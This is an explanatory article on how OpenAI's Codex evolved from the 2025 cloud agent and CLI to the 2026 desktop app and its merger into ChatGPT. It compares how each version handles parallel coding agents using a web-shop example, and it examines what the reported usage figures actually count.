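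The first was setup. Developers could spend hours recreating their own computer's software, permissions and settings in the cloud. For the web shop, that would mean the right version of Python, the shop's libraries and a test database. Until OpenAI added optional internet access on 3 June, agents had none during a task, so the programmer would also have had to install `pricelib2` in advance. If the upgrade agent needed another tool halfway through, it couldn't download one.

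OpenAI's engineers hardly noticed the problem because they all used a standard development environment. The team had built Codex cloud in about seven weeks. Its success among colleagues was little indication of how well it would suit a small company with an unusual setup.

Users also couldn't correct an agent during a task. The programmer could watch the export agent build its own calculation of order totals, but had to wait until it finished to tell it to use the existing one. Even a follow-up question then started a new cloud computer.

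The third cause was that the models hadn't been capable enough, as Alexander Embiricos, then the product lead for Codex, later acknowledged. Even GPT-5, which Every tested in Codex that summer before its release, tended to stop too early. By then, Every's staff were having Anthropic's Claude Code, released in February 2025, build whole features unattended. Claude Code ran in a terminal with the developer's existing files and tools, and the developer could interrupt it at any time.

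These causes made one another worse, since a weaker model needs more correction and Codex cloud gave users less opportunity to correct it. The people interviewed were explaining an old failure after a later success, and hindsight can make causes look clearer than they were. But OpenAI had already listed the lack of correction as a limitation in its launch post, and warned there that delegating to a remote agent took longer than editing interactively.

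Mia Glaese, a researcher on the team, concluded that they had failed to reach users on their laptops. Thibault Sottiaux then took over the team and focused it on agents that run locally.

### The IDE extension

The IDE extension also worked on the user's computer, in whichever project was open in the code editor. The user could follow the conversation in a panel beside the code, type corrections there and edit the same files by hand. As with the CLI, Codex made its changes directly in the user's folder.

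In September 2025 OpenAI connected the extension to the cloud. The publication Every reported that someone could start a job in the editor VS Code and hand it to Codex cloud before closing the laptop. The programmer could make the difficult early decisions about the upgrade locally, while its plan was still uncertain, then let it run in the cloud. This made correcting a cloud agent less of a problem, though the cloud still needed a working copy of the shop's setup.

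### Running several terminals by hand

Other programmers ran several local agents by opening more terminal windows. In *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, Willison (2025) describes doing this in October after initial doubts. Agents already wrote code faster than Willison could review it, so a second agent seemed likely to add to the review backlog.

Willison found three kinds of work that added little to the backlog. The first was research, such as testing whether two libraries work together, where nobody intends to keep the code. The second was small maintenance, such as removing a warning that appears during tests. The third was work that Willison had specified in detail. Such work added little because it is easier to check code against a design than to work out what a stranger's code is for. Willison still reviewed and merged only one significant change at a time.

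Willison ran Claude Code and the Codex CLI in several terminal windows, each in a different folder. Some engineers used worktrees to keep agents in separate folders, but Willison downloaded a fresh copy of the repository for each extra agent, often into the computer's temporary folder. He let some agents run without asking for approval when he was confident that no malicious instructions could reach them.

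Willison, an experienced programmer, usually sent riskier tasks to Codex cloud, often from a phone, though it hadn't become the main way to work. If something went wrong there, the worst likely result was a leak of source code, and most of his code was public anyway.

On 11 November, Willison (2025) said he had reached "six coding agents in six terminal windows at once", and called it a phase of "parallel agent delirium". Three months before the app came out, then, a programmer could already run as many agents as most people can supervise, but had to keep track of them personally.

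### The three web-shop jobs in each version

Suppose the web shop's programmer gives out the login repair, the export and the upgrade using the CLI in late 2025. The login agent can use the shop's normal folder. The other two need folders of their own:

```
cd ~/shop
git worktree add --detach ../shop-export main
git worktree add --detach ../shop-upgrade main
cp .env ../shop-export
cp .env ../shop-upgrade
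```

The programmer may also have to install the libraries in each new folder. They open three terminal windows, start Codex in each and type the prompts. If the upgrade agent displays a question about how to round old invoices while its window is hidden behind the others, the agent may wait until the programmer checks that window. When the agents finish, the programmer reads three diffs, merges the work and deletes the extra folders.

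In the May 2025 version of Codex cloud, the programmer first connects the GitHub repository and prepares the environment, then starts the three jobs with just three prompts. The upgrade agent can't get an answer about old invoices while it works, so it has to guess or finish with a question. The programmer may discover a wrong guess in the diff half an hour later.

In the app, the programmer starts three threads under one project, with the login repair in Local and the other two in worktrees. The app creates the worktree folders and can run a setup script in each. The programmer switches between threads in one window and reads each diff beside the conversation that produced it.

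| | CLI in late 2025 | Codex cloud in May 2025 | Codex app in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the agents run | The programmer's computer | OpenAI's machines | The programmer's computer |
| Preparation | Two extra folders, made by hand | A copy of the shop's setup in the cloud | A setup script for new worktrees |
| Following progress | Three terminal windows | A task list in ChatGPT | A thread list in one window |
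| Correcting an agent | Stop it and type a new prompt | Wait until the task ends | Stop it and type a new prompt, or steer it from 5 February |
| Keeping the jobs apart | Separate folders | Separate containers | Worktrees that the app creates |
| Collecting results | Git commands in each folder | A pull request, or changes copied to the computer | A diff in each thread, then a commit or sync |
| With the laptop closed | The agents stop | The agents continue | The agents stop |
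| The clash over `orders.py` | The programmer has to notice it | The programmer has to notice it | The programmer has to notice it |

The app takes less setup than Codex cloud because the development environment already works on the programmer's computer. It also requires less typing and remembering than the CLI, an advantage that grows with the number of threads and is close to zero for a single job. Andrew Ambrosino, who leads the app's development, told Every in February that he still sometimes used the CLI to start something quick.

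### What was new in February 2026

Most of the app's new features were for managing agents. Users could see all their threads in one view, comment on diffs, and schedule runs, and the app created worktrees for them. They could also dictate prompts and see diagrams and images in the conversation, which a terminal handles poorly.

The agent was the same as in earlier versions. OpenAI carried over users' settings and session history from the CLI and the IDE extension, so they could switch to the app without setting up their projects again. The app used the same kind of sandbox as the CLI, and a skill created in the app also worked in the terminal and the editor. OpenAI added a choice between terse and friendlier replies to all three at the same time.

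The team had planned for this kind of reuse. In the September interview that 龙 reports, Sottiaux said they had treated the agent and the product's interface as separate from the beginning. They wrote the CLI in Rust, a language known for speed and safety, although models were then better at writing other languages. The Pixel Pioneers' *How Codex is built* (2026) adds that the team wanted the agent to run in many environments, including small devices built into other equipment.

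OpenAI released mid-turn steering with GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February, three days after the app launched. Comparing the app that spring with the CLI the previous autumn therefore means comparing different models and controls as well as different interfaces.

### Why the app has no code editor

Sottiaux and Ambrosino told Every a week after the launch that they had wanted to experiment with a graphical program instead of a terminal. Sottiaux said a terminal begins to feel limiting when models can produce diagrams and images, or when a person runs many agents and loses track of them.

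The team decided not to build the app on an existing code editor, because an editor centres on files that a person edits and they expected people to give the editing to agents. Several companies had made AI coding products by modifying VS Code, whose source code is public, and Ambrosino said the team had considered doing the same "very seriously". Sottiaux compared giving work to an agent to working with a colleague. After discussing a feature with Ambrosino, he wouldn't open Ambrosino's editor and write it himself.

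Many editors let users arrange panels however they like, but the Codex team wanted the app's layout to show what a task needs at that moment. In plan mode, for example, the app replaces the usual prompt box with a quick way to answer the agent's questions. This leaves users with less to arrange but also less control over what stays in view.

The team used the app to build itself, and agreed to release it only if they wanted to use it for all their own work. According to 机器之心, Embiricos asked colleagues in the office each day whether they had used it as their main tool. By February, Ambrosino was writing 99 per cent of his code with it.

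Codex cloud's popularity inside OpenAI had earlier misled the team. The app's popularity there was better evidence, because the app runs on a person's existing computer and doesn't depend on OpenAI's standard environment. But OpenAI's staff are unusually skilled at working with agents, so they could manage without an editor more easily than most people.

In July 2026 OpenAI began letting users edit code directly inside a diff. The programmer can now correct the subject line of a refund email in the review pane without writing a comment for the agent or opening another program.

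### Whether the app would have failed in November

Ambrosino believes the app would have failed if OpenAI had released it in November 2025, according to the Lenny's Newsletter page for a June 2026 podcast interview, *OpenAI Codex lead on the new shape of product work*. According to Summify's automatic summary of the interview, his reason is that models improved between November and February.

Nobody can test this directly. In *Codex技术大佬亲自揭秘* (2026), the Chinese technology site 智东西's translation of the interview, Ambrosino says the team had only begun work on the app in November and didn't use it full-time at first. A November release would have been much rougher and could have failed for that reason too.

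The argument is still plausible. A list of ten threads is of little use if every agent needs help after two minutes, because the programmer can't leave any of them alone long enough to look at the others. Codex cloud also offered parallel agents before the models were ready, and few people adopted it. GPT-5.2-Codex may also explain why Codex usage had doubled before the app came out.

If Ambrosino is right, the interface deserves less credit for the app's success. It may have made better models easier to use in parallel, but it probably wouldn't have made up for weaker ones.

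### First reviews and objections

OpenAI launched the app at a difficult time. About two weeks earlier, Every had invited some 20 start-up founders to dinner and asked which AI tools they used most. In Every's *OpenAI Has Some Catching Up to Do* (2026), Shipper reports that almost all the programmers named Claude Code, and only one still preferred Codex. Shipper thought that the group would have been split a month earlier. The group was small and fashionable, but people like these are the first to try new coding tools.

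SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Codex app for macOS to speed up software projects* (2026) noted that Claude Code had recently passed $1 billion in annualised revenue and suggested that its growth may have led OpenAI to put more resources into Codex.

On launch day, Shipper wrote in Every's review that OpenAI had "nailed the interface" but built the app for "hardcore engineering". Every had made a similar criticism of Codex cloud in 2025, judging it better for technical people than for those who create software by describing what they want. In February, Sottiaux largely accepted this criticism and said a similar product for less technical people would come to ChatGPT later.

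A programmer with tidy terminal habits could already do most of what the app offered, but would have to type the simple commands for the web shop's two extra folders each time and remember which folder belongs to which job. Willison's point that the app is an interface over the CLI agent could therefore also count as an objection, though the same objection would apply to many useful programs.

The first version of the desktop app ran only on macOS. Windows users had to wait until March, and the CLI remained the practical choice for Linux users. OpenAI had built the app with Electron, a framework for making desktop programs from web technology, partly so that it could support other systems later.

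By May, opinion at Every had changed. Its *OpenAI Flips the Script* (2026) judged that Codex had pulled ahead of Claude Code in functionality, at least for the time being, and Shipper was using it as his main work tool. OpenAI had released new models and many new features since February, so it is hard to say how much the original design contributed to the change.

### From the Codex app to ChatGPT

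On 9 July 2026 the Codex app became the new ChatGPT desktop app. Existing users updated the app as usual, which added Chat and Work alongside Codex. Chat is for ordinary conversations, and Work is an agent for research, documents and other office tasks. OpenAI renamed the old ChatGPT desktop app ChatGPT Classic. According to 机器之心, the new app's macOS identifier is still `com.openai.codex`.

The web shop's programmer would have noticed little change in the basic workflow. OpenAI said the updated app opened in Codex for existing users and kept their projects and threads. Codex gained a side panel for reviewing pull requests and support for several repositories in one project. The CLI remained a separate program, and *ChatGPT Work and the Codex Unification* (Vaughan, 2026) describes the merger as mostly irrelevant to people who worked in the terminal.

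The merger was technically difficult because, as Sottiaux explained in September, ChatGPT ran entirely in the cloud while the Codex app's agents ran on the user's computer. OpenAI had to bring the agent to the cloud cheaply enough to include it in the $20-a-month Plus plan. In the cloud, ChatGPT Work now runs the complete Codex harness on a powerful virtual machine.

This caused some confusion at first. On 10 July, Willison quoted OpenAI's explanation that Work ran in the cloud on the web and on phones, while the desktop version could also use local files. Cloud conversations didn't appear on the desktop, according to the same explanation, which Willison thought didn't clarify much. OpenAI has since made cloud Work conversations available on the web, phones and desktop, but Codex keeps a separate history, and phone users reach their desktop threads through a Remote tab.

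With ChatGPT Work, OpenAI has returned to an idea behind the 2025 version of Codex. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Shipper that the right form for an agent was an AI in the cloud with its own laptop. Users can now redirect the agent during a task, the models are much stronger, and people who want a report or a spreadsheet don't have to recreate a programming environment first. These changes address all three causes of the earlier failure, at least for office work.

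Sottiaux calls the current switch between modes temporary. The goal is to let people do anything in ChatGPT that they can do in Codex, and vice versa. Someone who supervises several agents would then see the upgrade, the complaint report and the morning summary in one list, with code that needs careful review next to tasks that need only a quick look.

### What the usage figures count

OpenAI's usage figures rose steeply after the launch, but they count different things:

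| Period | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| The month before launch | More than 1 million | Developers who used any version of Codex that month |
| First week of the app | More than 1 million | Downloads of the app |
| March 2026 | More than 2 million | Weekly users of any version of Codex |
| June and July 2026 | More than 5 million | Weekly users of any version of Codex |
| October 2026 | More than 40 million | Weekly users of Codex and ChatGPT Work combined |

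Only the download figures are specific to the app, and people can download a program without continuing to use it. The weekly figures for Codex include people who use it only in the terminal.

The growth rates are also difficult to reconcile. According to the encyclopedia article *OpenAI Codex (AI agent)*, the March figure came with a statement that usage had grown fivefold since the start of the year. If that meant weekly users, there were about 400,000 in early January. In July, 机器之心's *Codex、ChatGPT为何合体？* (2026) reported that weekly users had grown more than fivefold since January to 5 million, which implies a January total of up to a million. OpenAI may have measured "usage" in March by something other than people, such as requests, or counted from a different week.

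A similar difference affects claims about who uses Codex. In May, Sottiaux said at an OpenAI forum event that most tasks in Codex no longer involved coding. In July, OpenAI said that more than 1 million people, or about a fifth of its weekly users, were using Codex for work outside software development. Both can be true because Sottiaux counted tasks, OpenAI counted people, and some people give Codex far more tasks than others.

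The jump to 40 million in October mostly reflects a wider definition. The October figure includes everyone who used ChatGPT Work even once that week, so it doesn't measure how many people adopted the workflow that OpenAI introduced in February.
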